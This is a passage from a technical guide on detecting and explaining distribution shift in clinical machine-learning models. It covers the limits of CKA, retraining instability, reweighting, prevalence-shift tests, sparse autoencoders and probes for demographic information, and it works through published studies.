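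**Outliers.** Large products dominate CKA, so one extreme case can decide the result. Suppose 200 cases have two uncorrelated features with variance 1. The new version reproduces every embedding except that of one average case, which it places 20 standard deviations away, perhaps because the file was damaged. CKA falls from 1 to 0.45. If two otherwise unrelated versions share this outlier, CKA rises from 0.01 to 0.40. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) analyses this sensitivity and the effects of other simple transformations.

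Staff can recompute CKA without the most extreme cases, or check neighbour overlap, which a single case can hardly change. They can also score each case separately. Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment, from *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), compares how similar a patient is to all the others in the old version with how similar the same patient is to them in the new one. Staff may then find that a low overall value comes from a single ward or scanner.

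In a workshop paper, *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, Davari and colleagues report that in some cases they could change CKA heavily without substantially changing the network's behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of networks compute exactly the same function even though their CKA is arbitrarily close to zero.

### What CKA can reveal about a model's reasons

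Two hypothetical model updates show how poorly CKA can track whether a model's reasons for its predictions have changed. In both, all features are uncorrelated, and opacity and the scanner mark each have variance 1.

In the first update, the old version has two features, opacity and the scanner mark. The new version keeps both features and their weights in the head, and adds a third feature for the patient's body size, with variance 9 and weight 0 in the head. Every prediction stays the same, for the same reasons, but the CKA between the two versions is only 0.16.

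In the second example, both versions have the body-size feature, which their heads ignore. The old version's other feature is opacity, which the new version replaces with the scanner mark. The new version's prediction therefore depends entirely on the mark, yet CKA between the two versions is 0.99 because body size accounts for most of the variation.

| Change | Effect on predictions | CKA | Procrustes distance |
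|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and head rotated by 90 degrees | None | 1 | 0 |
| Same offset added to every embedding, head unchanged | All scores move by the same amount | 1 | 0 |
| Large unused feature added | None | 0.16 | 1.07 |
| Opacity replaced by the scanner mark | The mark decides instead of opacity | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The Procrustes distance shows the replacement of opacity more clearly because it gives less extra weight to high-variance features. But it is even larger for the harmless added feature, so it can't distinguish the two situations either.

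A low CKA between versions shows that they arrange these cases differently, provided that there are enough cases and no outlier explains the result. But neither a low nor a high CKA shows whether the versions base their predictions on the same features. Only a test of which features each version relies on can show that.

A low value also needs a baseline, because retraining on the same data can lower CKA. The developer can retrain the old version from several random starts and compute CKA between these copies on the hospital's cases. If the copies score 0.85 with each other and the update scores 0.84 with the old version, the new data may have made little difference. If the update scored 0.5 instead, that would be a good reason to look for the features that changed.

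### REFORM-3D: the same scans at several slice spacings

CT and MR scanners record the body as a stack of slices, and the distance between slices varies from one hospital to another. Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *REFORM-3D*, tested how this spacing affects 12 frozen encoders. They resampled each CT scan to spacings of 1, 3 and 5 millimetres and each MR scan to 2, 4 and 6 millimetres, so the anatomy stayed the same.

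They measured cosine drift and CKA between the versions of each scan, then tested whether a classifier still worked when the spacing changed. They trained logistic regressions on embeddings at one spacing, for example to recognise which organs a scan contains, and applied them unchanged to other patients' scans at another spacing. The transfer score averages the accuracy for scans with the feature and the accuracy for scans without it, so guessing gives 50%.

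One encoder, VoCo, barely moved its embeddings but organised the scans less consistently than another, Med3DINO-SA. Both sets of embeddings below are averages over positions in the scan:

| Scans | Drift: VoCo / Med3DINO-SA | CKA: VoCo / Med3DINO-SA | Transfer: VoCo / Med3DINO-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 0.008 / 0.054 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 74.6% / 79.7% |
| Kidney CT | 0.007 / 0.058 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 46.1% / 49.2% |
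| Heart CT | 0.023 / 0.097 | 0.43 / 0.86 | 52.0% / 53.7% |
| MR | 0.001 / 0.017 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 71.1% / 83.5% |

A likely explanation is that VoCo's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. In one illustration, the average cosine similarity between the features of different organs was about 0.86 for VoCo and 0.37 for Med3DINO-SA. When embeddings are this closely aligned, even a small change in angle can be large relative to the differences between cases. Suppose every embedding has the value 10 on one feature, and patients differ only on a second feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Replacing the second feature with unrelated values destroys all information about the patients, but the average drift is only about 0.01. With many cases, CKA falls almost to 0 because it subtracts each feature's average, which removes the shared 10.

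The size of VoCo's disadvantage is uncertain. The kidney and heart transfer scores are close to chance, so only the abdominal CT and MR results are informative about transfer. The kidney set has only 69 scans, and the paper's formula is for ordinary CKA, which small samples can inflate. When Med3DINO-SA's class token was used instead of the average, VoCo had the slightly higher CKA on abdominal CT and MR, although its transfer was still worse.

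CKA did not reliably predict transfer either. Assefa and colleagues trained Med3DINO-SA and Med3DINO-REL on the same 62,638 scans and varied only how training handled the scans' geometry. With class tokens on abdominal CT, Med3DINO-REL had less drift (0.109 against 0.184) and a higher CKA (0.89 against 0.85), but Med3DINO-SA had better transfer (81.0% against 77.2%). On MR, the encoder GL-MAE had a CKA above 0.99 but a transfer score of 58.7%, which shows that an encoder can arrange scans very consistently and still leave out information the classifier needs.

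The transfer score covers only pairs of different spacings, so it can't distinguish an encoder that loses information when the spacing changes from one that never had it. A hospital should also record the classifier's accuracy on new patients at the original spacing. Resampling only approximates a change of scanner settings, because real thick slices also differ in noise and blur.

The same paper also reports "CKA" between groups of scans sorted by their original spacing, with values from 0.003 to 0.55, and describes these results as observational support. The groups share no scans, so there is no natural way to match the rows, and even the higher values may come from CKA's bias when there are few cases.

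### Retraining on the same data

Comparing embeddings does not show whether an update affects individual patients, but staff can check that by comparing the two versions' predictions. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, did this with records of about 1.6 million patients at Stanford. They predicted emergency admissions within 30 days, overall and for three diseases. For each of these four tasks, they trained a small neural network ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices in training.

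Overall accuracy stayed stable, but the order of the patients changed. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of patient pairs that two runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.93 for all emergency admissions, which means two runs ordered roughly 3% of pairs differently. For diabetes admissions it was 0.59, or about 21% of pairs. Only 701 of the some five million predictions used for development involved diabetes admissions, so the networks had little to learn from.

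Many of those pairs consist of two low-risk patients, whose order hardly matters. Giving more weight to the patients ranked highest raised τ to 0.98 for all admissions and 0.83 for diabetes. But the shorter the list of highest-risk patients, the more its membership varied between runs. This matters if a care manager can call only 30 people a month. In lists of that length, the share of each sex varied by about 10 percentage points between the ten runs.

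Averaging the outputs of ten networks raised τ for all emergency admissions from 0.93 to 0.98 and halved the variation in the share of each sex, while the AUROC stayed at 0.911. But a hospital then has to run ten networks and record ten embeddings per patient.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures of how much a single patient's prediction varies when a model is retrained. They retrain the model 100 times. The first measure is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the patient's predicted risks. The second is the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether the patient is above the treatment threshold. If 30 of the 100 models flag a patient and 70 don't, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 42%.

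In simulated data with 500 training patients, changing only the seed made a two-layer network's risk estimates vary over a range of 14 percentage points for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%. Drawing new training patients each time widened the range to 49 points. The seed's effect was therefore less than a third as large in this setting, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. Logistic regression with a deterministic fitting method gave the same risk every time on the same data. In real data on deaths after heart attacks, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Many of these patients were far above the decision threshold of about 7%, so the decision often stayed the same even when the risk estimate changed.

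Neither study compared embeddings. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tracked embeddings through repeated updates, but used everyday photographs. They trained an image network on a series of tasks and passed the same test images through it after each one. One method, replay, mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. With replay, accuracy on the first task stayed high although the embeddings of that task's images kept changing, especially in later layers. The similarities between images, measured with CKA, were much more stable than the individual embeddings.

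Si and Qin then added a penalty that held the first task's embeddings in place. The network still performed well on that task but was worse at learning new ones. A hospital that requires an update to leave all embeddings unchanged may therefore get a model that adapts poorly to new patients.

### Adding a new input

Some updates give the model a new kind of data that only some patients have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied this in 78,475 emergency department visits in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* Three hours after arrival, their original model predicted hospital admission from triage data and vital signs. The update added blood tests and other laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. To separate the effect of the new data from that of retraining, they also retrained the model on the old inputs alone.

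The update raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. With an alert list of the 20% of patients at highest risk, it flagged 38.4% of those who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8%. In a typical test set, that was about 38 of 889 such patients instead of 167. At a second hospital, the share was 4.9% instead of 22.6%.

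This happened mainly because the model had learned to treat a lack of tests as a sign of low risk. Adding only an indicator of whether a patient had test results cut the share caught to 9.6%. The indicator is informative because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. The updated model's predicted risks for untested patients were better calibrated than before, so a calibration check would have favoured the update.

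A comparison restricted to untested patients could also miss the problem. In one variant, Siddappa and colleagues froze the original model and added a separate term for the laboratory data. Untested patients kept the same order among themselves, but the alert list still included only 7.3% of those admitted, because tested patients now ranked above them. To detect this shift, staff have to compare the whole alert list before and after the update and count how many patients on each version lack the new data.

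Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results brought the share caught among untested patients back to 18.7%, and the list still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients. The repair was incomplete for untested Black patients, with the list catching 11.7% of those admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. These models were linear and had no embeddings to compare, but boosted decision trees dropped untested patients from the list in much the same way.

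## Finding out what changed

A new scanner, an older group of patients, a flu season and a different way of recording blood tests can all shift the embeddings by the same distance. Once staff have rerun the stored benchmark exams to rule out a software change, they can narrow down the cause. The easiest checks use only the details already stored with each case.

### Comparing like with like

The share of chest X-rays that were portable at Massachusetts General Hospital rose from 28% to 51%, and that change alone could shift a feature's average. Suppose the feature averages 1 in portable images and 0 in all others. Its overall average would rise from 0.28 to 0.51 even if neither kind of image had changed. Comparing each kind separately would show no shift.

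To get a single figure for the shift that the mix of cases doesn't explain, staff can reweight the reference cases:

weight = group's share of new cases / group's share of reference cases

Each portable reference image gets a weight of 0.51/0.28 = 1.82, and each of the other reference images gets 0.49/0.72 = 0.68. This weighting raises the reference average to 0.51. If the new average is 0.65, the mix accounts for 0.23 of the total shift of 0.37, and the remaining 0.14 needs another explanation.

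Reweighting makes the comparison noisier. With these weights, 1,000 reference images are only as informative as about 790 unweighted ones, so staff should recompute the noise floor. Reweighting also can't correct for a group missing from the reference window, such as images from a newly bought scanner.

Dividing cases by scanner, ward, sex and age band soon leaves groups of only a few patients. An alternative is to fit a logistic regression that predicts which window a case came from using only these stored details, then weight each reference case by its odds of belonging to the new window.

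For health records, it can be more useful to group patients by illness. *Exploring multi-site dataset shifts in electronic health records using time series features* groups patients who needed a diuretic in hospital by four prior conditions and compares them across five institutions. Ji and colleagues instead use an algorithm to search for the affected subgroup. A search through many groups will find some differences by chance, so staff should confirm the result on patients the search didn't use.

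A shift that disappears after reweighting can still matter if the model is less accurate for the groups that have grown, such as older patients in the Bern intensive-care unit.

### Separating prevalence from other shifts

Embeddings also shift when more patients are sick, and the stored details usually don't include the diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure that needs no diagnoses for the new cases:

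1. Compare the model's outputs in the two windows with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and compare embeddings from an encoder trained without labels using MMD. Correct for the number of tests.
2. If either comparison shows a shift, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs.
3. Resample the reference cases to match this prevalence.
4. Compare the embeddings again. If they no longer differ, the verdict is prevalence shift.
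5. If they still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed at first but no longer do, the verdict is a mixture of prevalence and covariate shift. Otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

For step 2, staff could work back from the alert rate, as in black-box shift detection, but Roschewitz and colleagues use a more general method that works with the full predicted probabilities. Let wᵢ be the new prevalence of diagnosis i divided by the old, and p(i | x) the model's predicted probability. The method looks for the values of w that come closest to making

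average over new cases of p(i | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j | x)

equal to the share of diagnosis i in the reference window. If pneumonia has become more common, the division gives less weight to cases that look like pneumonia, which undoes the change. The paper first defines w the other way up, as old prevalence over new, but its later formulas work only with new over old.

The researchers tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They drew samples with a known shift 200 times each and counted the correct verdicts:

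| Shift | New images | Correct verdicts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or other source of the images | 500 (250 exams for mammography) | 89% |
| Prevalence together with scanner or sex | 1,000 | 85% |

These samples contained only the kinds of shift that the procedure can identify, and real changes can make it give the wrong answer. Suppose that 10% of patients are sick and a new scanner doubles a model's false-positive rate from 10% to 20%, while its sensitivity stays at 80%. The alert rate rises from 17% to 26%. Estimating prevalence from the new alert rate and the old false-positive rate gives (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 23%, although the true prevalence is still 10%. Resampling the reference cases to 23% prevalence then makes the alert rates match, so the procedure could report a mixed shift when only the scanner has changed.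 Doctors can check the estimate by diagnosing a random sample of new cases. With 200 cases and a true prevalence of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out 23%.

The procedure also has no category for concept drift. In the moving-mean version of the two-feature example, the embeddings change but the scores don't, so with enough cases the result would be "covariate shift". But the relation between the features and the disease has also changed. It is safer to take "covariate shift" to mean that the change is not in prevalence alone. Roschewitz and colleagues add that their procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and suggest combining it with the stored details.

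### Looking at the most distinctive cases

Staff can use a domain classifier to find the scans or records that differ most. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided these classifiers because each new window requires training another one, but this adds little work if staff do it only after an alarm.

Among the held-out patients, staff look at the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the correct window, for example the top 20 new cases and the top 20 reference cases. They should mix in randomly chosen cases from both windows and judge all of them without knowing which is which. Otherwise they can't tell whether a fault is more common among the selected cases. This was a problem with the flagged X-rays in FAMOS.

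The most distinctive cases may not be typical of the change. If 2% of 1,000 new images are upside down, those 20 images could fill the list and hide a slight loss of contrast in all the others. Staff can remove such cases, retrain the classifier and review the new list.

*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) proposes interpretable methods for the same purpose, because a distance alone gives people little to act on.

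*Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* (Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing explanations of how sets of clinical notes differ. The researchers created artificial shifts between sets of real notes, so the correct explanation was known, and developed two ways to score a proposed one. They also introduced SIReNs, a method that explains a shift by selecting representative notes from each set. SIReNs worked well when a yes-or-no feature had changed markedly, but struggled with subtler changes. For continuous features, it performed far worse than an ideal method given the true shift.

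Changes in a continuous variable, such as age, are hard to show with examples. If the average age rises by a third of a standard deviation, a random new patient is older than a random earlier one only 59% of the time, so someone reading a few notes could easily miss the change. A table of average ages would show it immediately.

### Probing for suspected causes

If staff suspect a particular cause, they can train a probe, which is a small classifier, to recognise it from the embeddings. For example, they can label reference images as portable or not, train the probe on the embeddings of those images, and apply it to the new embeddings. This is most useful when the new window lacks the label, for instance because a scanner has stopped storing it.

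A probe can also show how much of the shift a factor explains. The analyst removes the probe's direction from every embedding and retrains the domain classifier. In the moving-mean version of the two-feature example, removing the scanner mark lowers the domain classifier's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64. The mark was therefore part of the shift, but the remaining feature, opacity, had changed too.

A probe can detect a feature that is correlated with its intended target. If most portable images in the reference window show very ill patients, a probe for portable machines may partly detect illness. Training it only on patients from one ward, or with the same diagnosis, reduces this risk. Even an accurate probe shows only that the embedding contains the information, not that the prediction depends on it.

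### Sparse autoencoders

Probes work only for causes that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others by rewriting the embedding as a few active features out of many. For an embedding z, it computes

h = ReLU(A(z − b) + c)

ẑ = Dh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, h is the list of new features, and ẑ is the embedding rebuilt from them. Training adjusts A, D, b and c to minimise

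‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The first term keeps the rebuilt embedding close to the original, and the second pushes most features to zero. The columns of the dictionary D are the directions that the features add to the embedding. People can often name a feature by looking at the cases that activate it most. This is much harder with the numbers in the original embedding, because each usually mixes several properties.

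To explain a shift, the analyst compares each feature's average between the two windows and ranks the differences. With 3,840 features, a test at the 5% level would flag about 192 of them even if nothing had changed. To limit these false positives, the analyst can apply the Bonferroni correction or confirm the top features on patients not used in the ranking.

### EXPOSE: the same tissue on two scanners

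In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find scanner-specific features. They used small round samples of prostate tissue from patients whose prostate had been removed to try to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. An Aperio scanner and a 3DHistech scanner had each scanned the same 8,141 samples, so any difference between the two sets of images had to come from the scanning and not from the patients.

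The method has four steps:

1. An existing pathology encoder, H0-mini, turns each patch of an image into 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on images from both scanners rewrites these as 3,840 features.
2. The features are averaged over each sample, and a linear domain classifier learns to tell the scanners apart.
3. The features with the largest positive weights, which point to the second scanner, count as scanner-specific. Masking sets them to zero.
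4. A new linear classifier learns to predict relapse from the remaining features, using only images from the first scanner.

Witte and colleagues also tried ranking features by negative weights or by absolute size, but positive weights gave the most consistent results on validation data. They then tested relapse prediction on images from both scanners and on four other sets that differed in where the sample came from or how the laboratory had prepared it. These are the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

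| Test images | Original embeddings | All sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Second scanner | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Much longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

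For the two scanners, masking 256 features raised the average AUROC by 0.012 over the original embeddings. But 0.009 of this gain came from the sparse autoencoder alone, and the remaining 0.003 is about the same size as the variation between training runs. There was also little loss of performance to repair, since the original embeddings predicted relapse slightly better on the second scanner than on the first.

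Across the four other sets, masking 3,500 features raised the average from 0.614 to 0.622. Witte and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of domain-specific information, but all four sets came from the first scanner. The largest gain was for samples from another part of the prostate, whose scanner, slice thickness and staining matched those of the training data.

The classifier may instead have improved because, with only 340 features left, it was less likely to overfit. Masking 1,024 features gave a lower average for these sets than masking none, which doesn't suggest a steady benefit from removing scanner information. Masking 3,500 features at random would help decide between the explanations, but the paper reports random masking only for a different measure. The 3,500 level was also the best of 13 on these same images, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

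That other measure, the Domain Robustness Index, compares how often a sample's 20 nearest neighbours share its relapse outcome with how often they come from the same domain, after allowing for chance. For example, with two outcomes and two scanners, if 60% of neighbours share the sample's outcome and 90% share its scanner, the index is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 − (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.6. Masking the scanner-specific features raised the index, while masking random features made little difference until about 1,000 were masked. This is better evidence that the ranking had found features related to the scanner.

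In the example images, the features that best separated the scanners often responded to the same tissue on both scanners, and some also responded to the background. A feature with a large weight may therefore represent real tissue that appears more strongly on one scanner, and masking the feature could remove useful information.

### Features from CT, MRI and patient records

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could name the features automatically. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings that two encoders, BiomedParse and DINOv3, produced from 909,873 CT and MRI slices. For each encoder's 100 most coherent features, a model that reads images and text wrote a description based on the images that activated the feature most strongly. A separate run of the same model then had to pick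 that description out of five. It succeeded for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected by chance for each encoder.

The descriptions covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and patient characteristics, all of which could help explain a shift. But no doctor checked the descriptions, and the scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence about features for disease.

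Ten sparse features recognised anatomy with an AUROC of about 0.80, which is 87.8% of BiomedParse's 0.907. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features retained only about 73% of the improvement over chance. Accurately reconstructing the embeddings is also poor evidence that features are meaningful. The autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variance in embeddings from an untrained network, yet their features recognised anatomy with an AUROC of at most 0.651.

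*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) did the same for a network that processes coded patient records. Some of the features made clinical sense. One responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white-cell count. Another responded to the combination of sedatives and opioids given to patients on ventilators.

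Only 21% of the features reappeared when the researchers trained the autoencoder with different random seeds. An analyst who finds that the "troponin feature" has changed should therefore train several autoencoders and check whether a similar feature changes in each.

The features also lost information. When applied to the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, they predicted death with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original embeddings and 0.864 for simple counts of the codes. A shift in the lost information would not appear in the ranking, so the embeddings could change while the list of features stayed the same.

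### When the dictionary no longer fits

A sparse autoencoder trained on reference cases may work worst on the shifted cases it is meant to explain. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that a distribution shift can rotate the main directions along which embeddings vary, while the autoencoder's dictionary stays aligned with the old directions. They call the distance between the two sets of directions the faithfulness gap and prove that the information lost grows roughly with the square of this gap.

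In the fixed-mean version of the two-feature example, the reference embeddings vary most along the direction (4, 1), which is mainly opacity. The later embeddings vary most along (1, 4), which is mainly the scanner mark. A dictionary containing only the first direction captures 63% of the variance in the reference period but 43% in the later one. A new dictionary of the same size, fitted to the later embeddings, would capture 63% again.

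Lim and colleagues correct this by rotating the dictionary towards the new directions and refitting it, using about 2,000 unlabelled embeddings. They tested the result on non-clinical language models by removing the 32 features that seemed most important for an output and measuring how much the model's score for that output fell. For GPT-2 Small on financial filings, the drop was 0.667 on a normalised scale with the old sparse-autoencoder dictionary and 0.809 with the adapted one, so the adapted dictionary reflected the model's computation better. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B on prompts designed to provoke false answers, the drop increased only from 0.789 to 0.794.

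The adapted features activate exactly as before, but they now stand for different directions, so their old names may be wrong. Training the autoencoder on both windows, as Witte and colleagues did with their two scanners, avoids much of this problem. But it produces a new set of features after every alarm, and the 21% figure suggests that many won't match the previous set. With either method, analysts should compare the rebuilding error between the windows. If it is clearly higher for the new cases, the dictionary doesn't capture part of the change.

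### Changes in how hospitals keep records

A health-record model can respond to a change in the records even when the patients haven't changed. Staff can find the most obvious cases without embeddings by listing the codes that appear in only one of the two windows.

**Diagnosis codes.** US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in October 2015, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. A frozen network has learned nothing about codes that were not in its training data, so other software has to translate or drop them.

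Translating between old and new codes may not remove the shift. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, merged the old and new codes in MIMIC-IV into broad shared chapters. The years still formed two groups, 2008 to 2013 and 2015 to 2019, with a transition year between them. Some chapters, such as imaging procedures, became more common and others less common, while the share of patients who died stayed stable. Models that predicted death in hospital generally did better on years from the same side of the switch as their training data.

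The researchers also found a statistically significant match between how the years grouped by data and how they grouped by model performance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same test gives a p-value of about 0.015 for two unrelated trends that each split 12 consecutive years near the middle, one after the sixth year and the other after the seventh. MIMIC-IV also hides exact dates, so the assigned years can be off by one. The models were collections of decision trees, so the study shows how the records changed but not how a network's embeddings would.

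The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008. Every measurement got a new code, with heart rate changing from 211 to 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested models on 21,877 intensive-care stays from before and after the switch. With the raw codes, the AUROC for predicting death fell by up to 0.29. The researchers also used clinicians' knowledge to group 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate. With these groups, the largest drop was 0.06.

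Retraining each year on all earlier data did not quickly solve the problem for models that used raw codes. Even recurrent neural networks, which process a record step by step, mostly failed to recover. The exception, a network designed to handle missing values, began to improve after about two years of data from the new system. Grouping codes into clinical concepts can also help a monitoring team diagnose a shift. If the shift disappears once both windows use the same concepts, the codes probably caused it.

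A measurement can change while its code stays the same, so matching names is not always enough. This happened at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, when a new laboratory kit altered results.

**Test ordering.** A missing test can be a sign of low risk, as in the emergency department update. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses "clinical presence shift" for a change in when and what staff record, even if the patients and their illnesses are the same. This shift changes both the observed values and their relation to the outcome.

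The researchers studied this by comparing weekday and weekend admissions, using 21 laboratory tests from 31,692 intensive-care patients. Patients who did well had fewer different tests if they arrived at the weekend. For each model, the researchers trained one version on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. The transfer loss is the difference in how well the two versions ranked patients by survival.

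Ignoring the timing of tests did not make a network more robust to such a change. A network that received only the test values had a transfer loss of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for one that also received the timing and a list of missing tests. A third network, which also learned to predict the next tests, had the same loss of 0.011. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so the study doesn't establish which approach is best, but it gives no support for leaving the timing out.

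To check whether a change in test ordering explains a shift, staff can delete results from the reference records until the number and timing of tests match the new window, then run the model on what remains. If the resulting embeddings resemble those from the new window, less frequent testing is enough to explain the shift. This works only if the hospital now orders fewer tests, because staff can't add results that were never measured.

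## Testing whether the prediction depends on what changed

An analyst who has traced a shift to a new scanner still doesn't know whether the shift affects the predictions. If the model has a linear head, a short calculation gives part of the answer.

### Splitting a shift along the head

Suppose the head has weights w = (0.8, −0.6) and the new scanner shifts every embedding by d. Every score then changes by w·d, the sum of each weight times the shift in its feature. A shift of (3, 4) has length 5 but changes no score, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A shift of (0.8, −0.6) has length 1 and raises every score by 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

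Any shift is the sum of an effective part, which points along w, and an ineffective part at right angles to it:

effective part = (w·d / w·w) w

ineffective part = d − effective part

For d = (2, 1), both w·d and w·w are 1, so the effective part is (0.8, −0.6). The ineffective part is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice as long but changes no score.

The more features an embedding has, the less a random shift of a given length tends to change the score. If w has length 1, a shift of length 1 in a random direction among 1,024 features typically changes the score by only about 0.03. A network that detects 14 findings has 14 sets of weights, and a shift leaves all 14 scores unchanged only if it is at right angles to every set.

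A small effective part doesn't prove that each feature still contributes the same amount to the score, because changes in different features can cancel out. The shift of (3, 4) adds 2.4 to every score through the first feature and subtracts 2.4 through the second, so the scores stay the same. If the features measure lung opacity and a scanner mark, the contributions of both have still changed considerably. The same happens in the moving-mean version of the two-feature example, where the whole shift in the averages is ineffective.

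Staff should therefore look at the separate contributions, wᵢdᵢ, as well as their sum. Individual coordinates of a real embedding rarely have a clear meaning, so named features are better for this. With a sparse autoencoder, feature j contributes (w·Dⱼ)hⱼ to the score, where Dⱼ is its column in the dictionary and hⱼ is its activation. These contributions leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If outcomes are available, staff can also break down the difference between the average sick patient and the average well patient this way, to see which features separate the two groups in each window.

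At earlier layers, the split is only approximate because the layers that follow are non-linear. Each patient has their own gradient g, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, in place of one shared set of weights, and g·d estimates the effect of a small shift d. Suppose part of the network computes max(0, z − 1). For a patient with z = 0.5, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of any shift is 0, but a shift of 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.5. Adding the shift to the stored embeddings, running the remaining layers and comparing the scores is more accurate.

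This example also shows how a frozen network can become sensitive to a feature that used to have no effect. Small differences in z don't affect the prediction while every patient has z below 1, but they start to affect it when patients have values above 1.

### Information in the embedding and information in use

A probe might identify the scanner perfectly from the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has no effect on the output of the head above. The embedding would then encode the scanner, but the prediction wouldn't depend on that information. Most research on this distinction concerns race and sex rather than scanners.

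Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Race was much harder to predict from obvious proxies, with an AUROC of 0.55 for body-mass index and at most 0.61 for disease labels. The networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

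This shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not that disease detectors use it. The paper also suggests that models use race in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but it bases this on earlier reports of unequal accuracy. Its own experiments did not establish any new disparity.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but race less accurately, and that the race predictions did not generalize well to another institution. Those predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

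Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined what a successful probe can prove. They took networks trained to detect disease, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained on everyday photographs and with one that had random weights. These are the AUROCs on CheXpert, for recognising each group against the others:

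| Training of the frozen layers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on photographs, with no X-rays, produced features about as useful for predicting race as those of the disease detectors. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute.

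A network trained to predict disease, race and sex together predicted race much better than the probes on disease detectors did, with an average AUROC about 0.17 higher, but was no better at detecting disease. Its embeddings varied mainly by sex along the first principal component, by disease along the second, and by race along the third and fourth. This suggests that the network kept the three kinds of information largely separate.

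The separation wasn't complete. Patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) also differed significantly from healthy patients along the first component. In the network trained only on disease, scores for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients even after the researchers matched the groups for age and disease prevalence. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, but noted that looking at plots can miss weak relationships.

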